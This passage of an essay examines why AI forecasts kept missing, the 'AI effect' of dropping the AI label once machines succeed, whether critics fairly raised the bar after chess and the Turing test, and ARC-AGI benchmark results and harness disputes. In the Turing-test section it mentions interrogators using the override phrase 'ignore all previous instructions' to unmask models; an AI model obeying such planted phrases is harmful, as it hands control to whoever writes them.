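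This mistake can keep a forecast the same distance away even without habit or incentives. In an invented example, a field has to solve ten problems and starts with the easiest. The first takes one year, the second takes two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55 years. The forecaster knows how many problems remain and assumes that each will take as long as the one just solved.

| Problems solved | Years so far | Forecast of years left | True years left |
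|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 52 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 24 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 6 | 21 | 24 | 34 |
| 7 | 28 | 21 | 27 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 19 |
| 9 | 45 | 9 | 10 |

From year 3 to year 36, every forecast is between 16 and 25 years. (Armstrong and Sotala found their bump in the same range, but this is a coincidence.) The field advances throughout, and the forecaster revises the estimate after every problem. Yet anyone listening during those decades would wrongly conclude that the field was always about twenty years from success and that its forecasters learned nothing. Towards the end, the forecasts become quite accurate. In this example, the joke holds for a third of a century before it stops being true, and there is no sign of the change in the forecasts until late.

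The timing of people's most confident forecasts can help distinguish the first-step fallacy from mere habit. If these forecasts cluster just after a new method's first successes and become rarer as the method runs into trouble, the fallacy is probably at work. The early history fits this pattern reasonably well, since the boldest forecasts came soon after the first successes with theorems, games and simple translation. People have made the same mistake since the 1960s. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord's list of fourteen errors includes assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing and believing that the current benchmark is the last one.

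Dreyfus also argued, less convincingly, that people rely on abilities nobody could program into a digital computer, such as a vague awareness of what matters in a situation, a sense of what is essential and a tolerance for ambiguity. He thought activities that depend on these would require an entirely different sort of machine. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Digital computers did go on to beat the best human chess players, and they now handle ambiguous sentences well enough to hold a conversation, although they do so with programs that learn from examples, which are very different from the hand-written rules Dreyfus was attacking. He was right that early success proved little about what computers would eventually do, but the same was true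 of early failure.

### What people find easy

The forecasters misjudged which problems were hard, partly because of *Moravec's paradox*. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

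His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so much that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow and clumsy at it. They therefore admire someone who can prove a theorem, but not someone who can find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard they are for people will watch a computer prove theorems and conclude that most of the work is done.

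In the table of ten problems, the forecaster knew how many were left. Moravec's paradox suggests that the real forecasters did not, because they didn't count the things a toddler can do. Suppose a field has a list of ten problems that take two years each, and every time researchers solve one, they discover another that nobody had listed. They will solve a problem every two years, but will always have twenty years of work left.

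If this explanation is right, the tasks that keep forecasts from coming true should be ones that come easily to small children and animals, not ones that look advanced. That fits Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, since much of the work they still can't do is physical. Simon anticipated some of this in his essay on the corporation of 1985. The explanation fits less well with a failed forecast about purely intellectual work, unless that work turns out to depend on common sense. The effect should also fade, because researchers who have been surprised once by the difficulty of such tasks should allow for them in later forecasts.

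### The case of fusion

Fusion power is the technology that people most often compare with AI in this respect, and it suggests another explanation, which is that a forecast can depend on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion with several possible budgets. The planners expected a demonstration reactor to run in about 1990 with the most generous budget, and in about 2005 with a moderately growing one. If spending stayed level, they thought that practical fusion power might never come.

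In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration fusion plant by the turn of the century, but it never voted the funds to match, and the fusion budget shrank in real terms over the next two decades. The forecasts of 1990 and 2005 did not exactly fail, because nobody met their conditions. If a job takes twenty years of well-funded work and that work never starts, an honest engineer will say "twenty years" every year. The engineer seems foolish only when people repeat the forecast without its condition.

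Money is only part of the explanation, though. The partners in ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to switch it on in about 2016. In 2024, after spending many billions, the organisation moved the start of research to 2034. Both dates were about ten years away when they were set, although the later milestone involves a more complete machine.

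Lack of funding is hard to use as an excuse for the famous early AI forecasts, because Simon and Minsky did not make them conditional on a budget. The cuts of the late 1960s and 1970s may well have delayed the field, but the money that returned in the 1980s went largely to expert systems and did not bring human-level AI noticeably closer. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, the predicted wait should shorten when spending rises. It has done so in the surveys since 2022, but AI systems also visibly improved in those years, so we can't tell from the surveys whether researchers were responding to the spending or to the improvements it paid for.

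Slow progress is also easier to judge in fusion than in AI, because nobody has an agreed set of figures for measuring progress towards human-level AI. Fusion researchers know how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, before a reactor gives out more energy than it takes in, and they can measure how far each machine falls short. A sceptic who hears that fusion is thirty years away can at least ask to see those figures.

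## Do people stop calling something AI once machines can do it?

AI has no measurements like those in fusion research, so people judge it partly by which machines they are willing to call AI, and they often change their minds about that. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) opens by comparing AI with fusion power, as a technology that attracts hype but never succeeds, then argues that AI had succeeded without anyone noticing. By 2002 software could read handwritten postcodes, land aircraft in difficult conditions and spot unusual spending for nine of the top ten American credit-card companies. All of this had once counted as AI research, but whenever researchers turned a mundane problem into a useful product, people decided that it had never been AI.

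The tendency to stop calling something AI once machines can do it is known as the AI effect. People have been describing it for more than fifty years, though several of the best-known quotations about it are slightly wrong or hard to trace.

### Checking the quotations

The earliest version O'Toole found dates from 1971. Michie, who ran the 1972 survey of computer scientists, credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Researchers generally work on unsolved problems, so the remark is harmless as a description of their field. But it doesn't work as a definition of AI, because AI could then never arrive, whatever computers did.

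Pamela McCorduck complained in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking. Writers often cite the 2004 second edition, but O'Toole dates the sentence to 1979, so McCorduck was describing reactions to roughly the field's first two decades.

The most popular version is probably "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page of his own adages, Tesler says that this is a misquotation and that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

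Hofstadter's version is close to Raphael's and concerns the name of a research field. Tesler was talking about what people will accept as intelligence. He suggested that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

Brooks, the roboticist, complained in 2002 that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical" and people say it is "just a computation". Prospect quotes only the first part, then says in its own words that the thing becomes boring old computing. Wikipedia's *AI effect* cites a March 2002 *Wired* article by Jennifer Kahn for Brooks's remark.

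The remark that no one calls it AI once it works is the least well documented. O'Toole could not find anyone attributing it to McCarthy before October 2011, the month he died. The three books O'Toole checked all rely on a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi in Communications of the ACM, which quotes McCarthy without giving a time or place. But the attribution first appeared in Meyer's 2011 obituary, *John McCarthy*, where Meyer says he heard the remark from McCarthy himself. Meyer had taken McCarthy's programming course at Stanford, so his account is decent evidence that McCarthy said it, but not that he coined it, because "If it works, it isn't AI" was already circulating anonymously in 1984.

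### When the mystery goes

These complaints combine several different things that can happen to a successful program. Brooks was talking about understanding. A program seems less clever to someone who has seen the steps it follows. The programmer Beau Sheil made a similar point from the builder's side in 1983, when he said that if you know what you're doing, or find out, it isn't AI anymore.

Understanding how a machine works is a bad reason to deny that it is intelligent. Brains presumably work by some process too, and explaining that process would not make people less intelligent. But seeing the steps can sometimes be informative. A user who discovers that an impressive program only looks up stored answers learns that it will be useless on any question whose answer isn't stored.

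Some critics also never thought the achievement would prove anything. A sceptic writing in The American Scholar starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. He takes this to mean that computers can do everything people know how to instruct them to do, and nothing else. He therefore expects computers to keep performing feats that look like thinking, and critics like him to keep denying that they are. He may be wrong, but he can deny that a new feat is thinking without changing his standard.

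Searle's reaction to Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a similar case. He said that IBM had invented "an ingenious program, not a computer that can think", which Vardi cites as an example of people dismissing an AI milestone. But Searle had been making his Chinese Room argument since 1980, so he didn't change his test after Watson won, although one can fairly complain that no behaviour would satisfy him.

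Showing that a standard moved requires finding a person, or at least a community, that said a task required intelligence and then, after a machine did it, said it didn't. McCorduck names nobody in her sentence, and the critics in her "chorus" may have been different people each time.

### When a technique takes the name of its job

People can also stop calling a working technique "AI" without judging whether it is intelligent. Packt, a publisher of programming books, calls the route-planning method A* search a "classic example" of the AI effect. Raphael, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson published the method in 1968, and it came out of the work on Shakey, the Stanford robot that *Life* described inaccurately.

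A* builds up many partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the smallest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go. On a road map, *h* can be the straight-line distance to the destination. If one route has covered 30 km with 50 km left in a straight line, and another has covered 20 km with 70 km left, their totals are 80 and 90, so A* extends the first. As long as *h* is never more than the true remaining distance, the first complete route that A* selects is a shortest one.

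Drivers call route-finding software satellite navigation, and programmers call it a search algorithm. Both names are more useful than "AI" because they describe what the software is for. Speech recognition likewise reached the public as voice dialling and dictation, and character recognition as mail sorting. Programs that learn to classify messages became known as spam filters.

Meyer says that garbage collection, in which a computer automatically finds and reuses memory that a program no longer needs, was once advanced artificial intelligence and is now just an algorithm that stops a smartphone from freezing. The example is doubtful. McCarthy, an AI researcher, built a garbage collector for Lisp, the language he had designed, but he also proposed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer, and hardly anyone would call that intelligent. Lists of things that "used to be AI" tend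 to include the field's tools along with its goals.

In one respect, programs lost the name AI almost by definition. According to an article on the risks of AI in Communications of the ACM, AI researchers sometimes called their approach "heuristic programming", and an early doctoral thesis defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". By that definition, a program that always gets the right answer is not heuristic.

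McCarthy complained that programs lost the name "AI" when they succeeded, but researchers also dropped the name because of the field's failures. According to Prospect, from the late 1980s they gradually abandoned "AI" for the names of specialities such as neural networks and case-based reasoning. In those years the expert-systems boom collapsed and "AI" became a bad word to put on a grant application.

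A panel of scientists convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) described the same pattern in 2016, in a text reissued in 2021 as *Defining AI (Annotated)*. The panel placed thermostats and calculators on a broad spectrum of intelligence, but also remarked that simple devices like the calculator bear little resemblance to "today's AI". These claims are consistent, because a calculator can have some small degree of intelligence even though AI researchers stopped working on calculators long ago.

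### When people redefine themselves

Psychologists have tested something close to Tesler's psychological explanation. Santoro and Monin, who published their experiments in 2023, became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI could not yet do.

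*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do to some extent, such as using language, using logic, recognising faces and doing computations. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. People rated humans higher on all 20, which must include doing computations, though the gap was much smaller for the attributes shared with AI.

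In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees.

Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total. Mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the result. They also tested whether participants were telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, and whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect, but neither explained the result.

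They called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from what Tesler described. They had expected readers of the AI article to rate the attributes that machines shared as less essential to being human. Instead, those readers rated logic and language as essential as before, and love and morality as more so. Tesler's theorem implies that people discount a task once a machine can do it, which these participants did not do. They were also answering a question about being human rather than about intelligence, and somebody could consistently think that a machine is intelligent and that love is what makes people human.

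The experiments therefore support the motive Tesler suggested better than his conclusion. One team ran them all, so the evidence is weaker than if other researchers had replicated the results, and the participants took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. The list of attributes is also dated, because it is much less obvious to someone who chats with a language model that a machine cannot have a sense of humour or a personality.

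Other experiments found almost the reverse. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who encountered machines with social and emotional abilities credited them with a humanlike mind, then judged real people to be less human. PsyPost describes a study in which participants saw an emotional, dancing robot. They went on to see people as more mechanical or animal-like if the robot's other abilities were comparable to a person's, but as more human if they had been told it also had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision.

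This study measures how human other people seem, not which attributes matter most to being human, so it doesn't refute Santoro and Monin. But it suggests that people contrast themselves with a machine mainly when the machine is plainly unlike them. If so, the urge to redefine humanity could weaken as machines become more humanlike.

### The word has widened too

The AI effect alone would keep narrowing what people call "AI", but over the past fifteen years or so, people have gone back to calling many things AI.

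The term "AI" has always been loose. Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term even in the Dartmouth proposal. McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name for the diverse problems they wanted to work on, one that would appeal to their funders and set them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field. A name chosen to cover unrelated projects can easily be extended to new ones.

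The biggest recent addition to what people call "AI" is machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, which for years went mostly by its own name. In *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, Artzi endorses the view that machine learning researchers did not willingly adopt the label "AI", and that it came from outside the field, through funding initiatives and public communication. Someone who studied neural networks throughout could have seen their work stop being called "AI" in about 1990 and regain the label in about 2015.

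Product marketing has also helped spread the term. Companies now advertise fraud detection, dictation and shopping recommendations as AI, all technologies that Prospect said nobody noticed in 2002. Software that controls opponents in computer games had kept the name all along, though much of it was simple and its programmers understood it perfectly well. Prospect itself refers to such software as "AI systems". There seem to be no good figures on how far the word has spread, so it is hard to say whether it now covers more than it did in the 1960s. O'Toole thinks the habit of excluding solved problems "may be obsolete".

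A small example from Wikipedia supports the same conclusion. Its article *Artificial general intelligence* has a section on "AI-complete" problems, which may require general intelligence to solve as well as people do. One is translation, because a good translator has to follow the argument, know what the text is about and reproduce what the author meant. In April 2024 a notice above the section asked for an update, on the grounds that large language models had arguably solved most of these problems. An editor influenced by the AI effect would instead have argued that translation had never belonged on the list.

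### Why AGI needed a name

The coining of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is better evidence that the meaning of "AI" did not simply shrink. If every successful program had lost the name, "AI" could have been kept for human-level machines, which nobody had built. But by the late 1990s, people also called chess programs and expert systems AI. Gubrud used the new phrase in 1997 to distinguish machines that could reason with general knowledge from these programs.

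The phrase caught on only after others reinvented it. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of essays on machines with general intelligence, and Legg, a former colleague, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither knew that Gubrud had already used it. The name spread after the book came out in 2007.

"AGI" refers to roughly the original goal of AI, and was needed because "AI" had come to mean something easier. The machine Simon predicted in 1960, capable of any work that a man can do, was at least as demanding as most later versions of AGI. But people who had promised AI now said that AI was here and AGI was still to come, so a listener could easily think they had introduced a harder test after machines passed the old one.

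Prospect's 2002 verdict on the same machines depended on how it defined AI. It judged AI a flop as an attempt to build a mind like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but an outstanding success as an attempt to get machines to do things that used to require a human mind.

### What a change of name can do to a forecast

A 1970 forecast that machines would read handwritten postcodes by 2002 would have come true, whether or not people call that AI. But if the forecast had been only "artificial intelligence by 2002", readers who count postcode reading as AI would say it came true, while those who expected a machine like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* would say it didn't.

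The AI effect therefore can't explain why Simon's forecast for 1980 failed, and it shouldn't affect the survey dates for HLMI either. But it can make people feel that nothing has happened since 1956. Someone who has forgotten that reading handwriting was once a hard problem may well underestimate the field's progress.

The one exception is a forecast whose criterion includes the word whose meaning shifts. Turing predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The critics McCorduck described, who said of each new program that it wasn't thinking, were doing the contradicting that Turing expected to die out. His forecast was about how people would talk, so it could fail however good the machines became, if people kept denying that they were thinking.

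Shifting definitions also affect Minsky's 1967 forecast that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If people stop counting a task as intellectual once a machine can do it, the only tasks that still count are those machines can't do, and the forecast could never have been right. A fair check would need a list of intellectual tasks drawn up in 1967 and left unchanged, so that chess would still count thirty years later.

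## Was it reasonable to raise the bar after chess and the Turing test?

Anyone who listed intellectual tasks in 1967 would have put chess near the top. After a machine beat the world champion thirty years later, many people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. Critics say they raised the bar to deny machines credit, looking for a harder test once people were no longer better at chess.

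The usual defence of raising the bar is that chess mattered only as a stand-in for general ability, which is hard to test directly. People chose chess because it seemed to need general ability, and the way the machine won showed that it didn't. The argument is respectable but also very convenient, because people can call any test a bad stand-in after a machine has passed it.

### How much a pass should count

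Suppose someone thinks a new AI system has a 5% chance of being general, meaning that it could learn most of the things a person can, and a 95% chance of being narrow. Suppose also that every general system would pass a certain test and that a narrow one has a 10% chance of passing. Of 1,000 such systems, all 50 general ones would pass, along with 95 of the 950 narrow ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50 in 145 chance, or about 34%, of being general.

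Then somebody discovers a narrow method that always passes the test. All 1,000 systems can now pass, but still only 50 are general, so a pass leaves the chance that a system is general at 5%, where it started. Someone who would have been impressed by a pass before the discovery can therefore fairly be unimpressed by one afterwards.

| Chance that a narrow system passes | Chance that a system that passes is general |
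|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The best tests are those that narrow systems rarely pass. Because of Moravec's paradox, these are not necessarily the tests people find hard, so choosing a task that only brilliant people can do may not make a test any better.

The answer depends on the left-hand column, the estimated chance that a machine without general ability would pass each test. A critic who has already decided that machines cannot think can enter 100% there after every success. An honest critic who put 10% for chess, and then saw a narrow machine win, has reason to doubt their judgement of which tasks need general ability. They should be less confident about the next test they choose.

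A fair change of standard should therefore come with evidence about *transfer*, meaning whether a system that passes the test can also do the other things the test stood for. If it can't, a narrow method can evidently pass the test, and the number in the left-hand column should go up.

Critics can reasonably drop a test after a machine passes it, but they should also name the replacement, and say what a pass would show, before machines succeed at it. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have done this. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they listed ten quite different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

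Finally, the standard should apply to people too. Grandmasters also use openings that other players worked out, so a standard that excludes a chess program for doing this would exclude them as well.

### Chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. They reasoned that, since no computer could examine every possible game, a good program would need some judgement about which moves deserved attention, and that this kind of judgement ought to be useful elsewhere.

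There was already evidence against the idea. In their 1983 book, which Muehlhauser quotes, Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional and brilliant people who play mediocre chess. Anyone at a chess club in 1958 could have noticed this, so the complaint seems fair, although Feigenbaum and McCorduck think it is no use pointing this out in hindsight.

Deep Blue needed much less judgement than Newell, Shaw and Simon expected. At each turn it tried out possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these lines on factors such as material and king safety, then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Suppose one move allows replies that score +3 or −5 for Deep Blue, and another allows replies that score +1 or 0. The opponent would choose −5 in the first case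 and 0 in the second, so Deep Blue plays the second move.

Specially built chips let Deep Blue examine up to about 200 million positions a second. Engineers decided what its scoring of those positions should reward, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. It beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, but it could not have played draughts.

The skill of machines built for chess therefore did not transfer to other tasks, and it was fair to stop treating chess as a test of general ability. The mistake is easy to understand, because people learn chess with the same brain they use to learn languages and find their way around a strange town, so even an otherwise unexceptional grandmaster can do thousands of other things.

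People who complain about the AI effect rarely name anyone who changed their standard, but Douglas Hofstadter changed his in public. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had speculated that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a player could do without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

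Hofstadter's change of mind was fair. He admitted that he had been wrong, and his reason was about how the machine played. Deep Blue's inability to do anything else supports that reason. But he had already misjudged once which tasks need general intelligence, so his next suggestion deserved a little less trust.

Deep Blue did what Simon had predicted a machine would do, though later than he expected, so it would be unfair to say that it achieved nothing.

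### The Turing test

The Turing test looks like a much better stand-in for intelligence than chess, because the interrogator can ask about anything. For decades, programs did badly at it. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize for a robust pass, and the contest ended in 2020.

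In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test. At an event at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot posing as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human after five minutes of typed conversation. That is 33%, just over the commonly used pass mark of 30%, and the program would have fallen short if it had persuaded two fewer judges.

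Critics objected that the character excused the program's failures, since a boy writing in his second language can misunderstand a question, or know nothing about a subject, without seeming like a machine. They were right that the result showed very little about intelligence. But anyone who denied that the program had reached Turing's figure was changing the rules, because Turing had never said the machine must pretend to be an educated adult.

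Fooling interrogators 30% of the time, the figure taken from Turing's 1950 prediction, is weak evidence of general ability because a simple program can nearly do it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games overall, and in 27% in one of the two groups.

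Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, registered before they began, that interrogators should do no better than guessing. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes said which was the person. The 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers each played eight rounds, sometimes as the interrogator and sometimes as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

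The Turing test is harder for a machine when the interrogator talks to a human and the machine at the same time. In an earlier experiment, where people talked to only one of them at a time, they judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. In side-by-side tests of older language models, interrogators correctly identified the machine in more than 90% of games.

The table shows how often interrogators chose each program over the real person. The basic instructions were only to convince the interrogator that the model was human, with some background such as recent news. The persona instructions added that it should write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, doesn't know much and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

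| Program | Instructions | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall by Turing's figure even with basic instructions, so his forecast had come true by 2025 at the latest. By the stricter standard, only the persona versions passed in both groups. The persona version of GPT-4.5 exceeded that standard, with interrogators choosing it over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four.

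Critics could obviously make the same objection to the 19-year-old that they made to Eugene Goostman. Jones and Bergen reply that the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game, so superficial tricks might make it lose but could not make it win on their own. This is a little too strong, because some interrogators chose ELIZA for being sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, so a surface feature evidently can win a game. But ELIZA won fewer than a quarter of its games and GPT-4.5 won almost three-quarters, so GPT-4.5's result must depend on more than surface features.

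One can also blame the interrogators, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate ones said something strange to see what would happen, or used familiar tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer tests, expert judges and payment for accuracy. These would be good new tests, and perhaps they would catch GPT-4.5 easily, but that would not undo its result on the test Turing described, which gave an average interrogator five minutes.

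The lowest scores in the table give a better reason to stop relying on the Turing test. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain tax law, yet it did no better than a 1960s chatbot that can do neither. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without teaching the model anything. The test was measuring what Jones and Bergen call "humanlikeness" rather than general ability.

Some interrogators identified the real person by what that person didn't know. A machine that knows a great deal therefore has to hide it to pass, so a general system might fail. The calculation with the 1,000 systems assumed that all the general ones pass. If only half of them do, and narrow systems still have a 10% chance, a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 5% to about 21%, instead of 34%.

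It was reasonable to drop the Turing test as a measure of general ability, and many critics had done so long before 2025. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that it might be too easy back to 1964. People who had always agreed with that complaint did not raise the bar when GPT-4.5 passed. Someone who had cited the test for years as proof of what machines lacked, then lost interest in it in March 2025, has a weaker defence. They also can't simply compare GPT-4.5 to Deep Blue, which could only play chess. GPT-4.5 can chat, translate, summarise and write code, so the objection that success at chess did not transfer to other tasks applies much less well here.

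### ARC-AGI

The people behind the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks planned early on to keep replacing their tests. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The series is meant to measure the gap between existing systems and AGI, which the paper calls "definitionally a moving target".

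In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win.

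| Version | Released | What it was meant to test | Early result | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Learning a new rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 97.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | The same, with several steps of reasoning | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 90.4% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Exploring, finding a goal and planning | 0.5% (best model at release) | 30.2% |

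The figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The competition winners had to work with limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's, but the rise is far too large for that limit to explain all of it.

Did ARC Prize have good reason to move on from the first version? The best evidence is how little success at it transfers. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but 2.55% on version 3. Several other models show the same pattern. Whatever the grids require, a system can have plenty of it and still be hopeless in an unfamiliar game. (Some of the low scores may be partly the fault of the test setup, which matters a great deal in version 3.)

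When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids that contained only numbers, the model correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colours ARC-AGI uses. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training, and suggests that developers could have generated millions of similar tasks for practice. The colours show that the model knew the format, but not how much of its score came from practice.

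The paper's discussion of Go is less careful. It attributes AI's superhuman performance at the game to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts", but games of Go soon reach positions that nobody has played before, where a program that could only retrieve old positions would have nothing to retrieve. The fair objection to a Go program is that, like Deep Blue, it can't do anything else.

ARC Prize does well at stating its standards in advance. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), it previewed version 3 in July 2025, and the winning entry in that year's competition scored only 24% on version 2. The foundation was therefore planning a new test before machines had passed the old one. In January 2026, two months before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed what the new version would require, including exploration, planning and memory, and repeated the rule that every version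 should be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

The claim that "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is misleading. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them could finish it, even if the other eight failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making people look worse, but one would expect a figure well below 100% from the scoring rules. A player who needs twice as many moves as the median successful human gets (½)², or 25%, for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. A critic who compares a machine's score with 100% is holding it to a standard that most people would not meet.

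The test setup caused a bigger argument. At first, the foundation said that its official results would use no special software around the model, and for good reason. One custom-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the setup's designers had evidently put in knowledge that helped with only some games. Then in July 2026, OpenAI pointed out that the official setup threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With the reasoning kept and the record condensed instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

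ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on two setups when the model came out in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on a setup that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context. The choice of setup made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% on the second setup with its effort set to "none". Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did too. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

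The rule change helped the machines in this case. It also makes the test fairer, in the sense of treating people and machines alike, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who had to start each move with only a few notes to remember by would surely do worse. The 62.7% figure is still better for comparing different companies' models, since they all get the same setup. Chollet conceded in The Decoder that using different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost clearly.

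Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people, even when they could finish the games. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported that it had been wrong and that Astra "clears this bar". The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted, before bonuses. A future version could reasonably count money as part of efficiency, but it would be unfair to use cost now to argue that Astra didn't really pass, because the foundation had chosen to score moves.

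Models other than Astra also scored highly. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize listed a newer OpenAI model at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove it. The launch announcement contains no such warning, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* gave readers quite a different impression. But by April, months before Astra became public, the paper had said that the gap was a moving target and that new versions would be necessary. That caution was less plain than the one ARC Prize says it gave.

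A foundation that can always release another version of its test could, in principle, withhold credit for ever. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a good rule because it ties the standard to what people can do and sets a point at which to stop raising it.

The next generation of tests may require abilities that most people lack. ARC Prize is considering how to measure "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Very few people could produce an important invention during an afternoon test, and none could redesign their own brains. These abilities may be excellent things to measure in a machine, but a machine that failed such a test could still match most people at everything they can do.

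## Has artificial general intelligence arrived under any stated definition?

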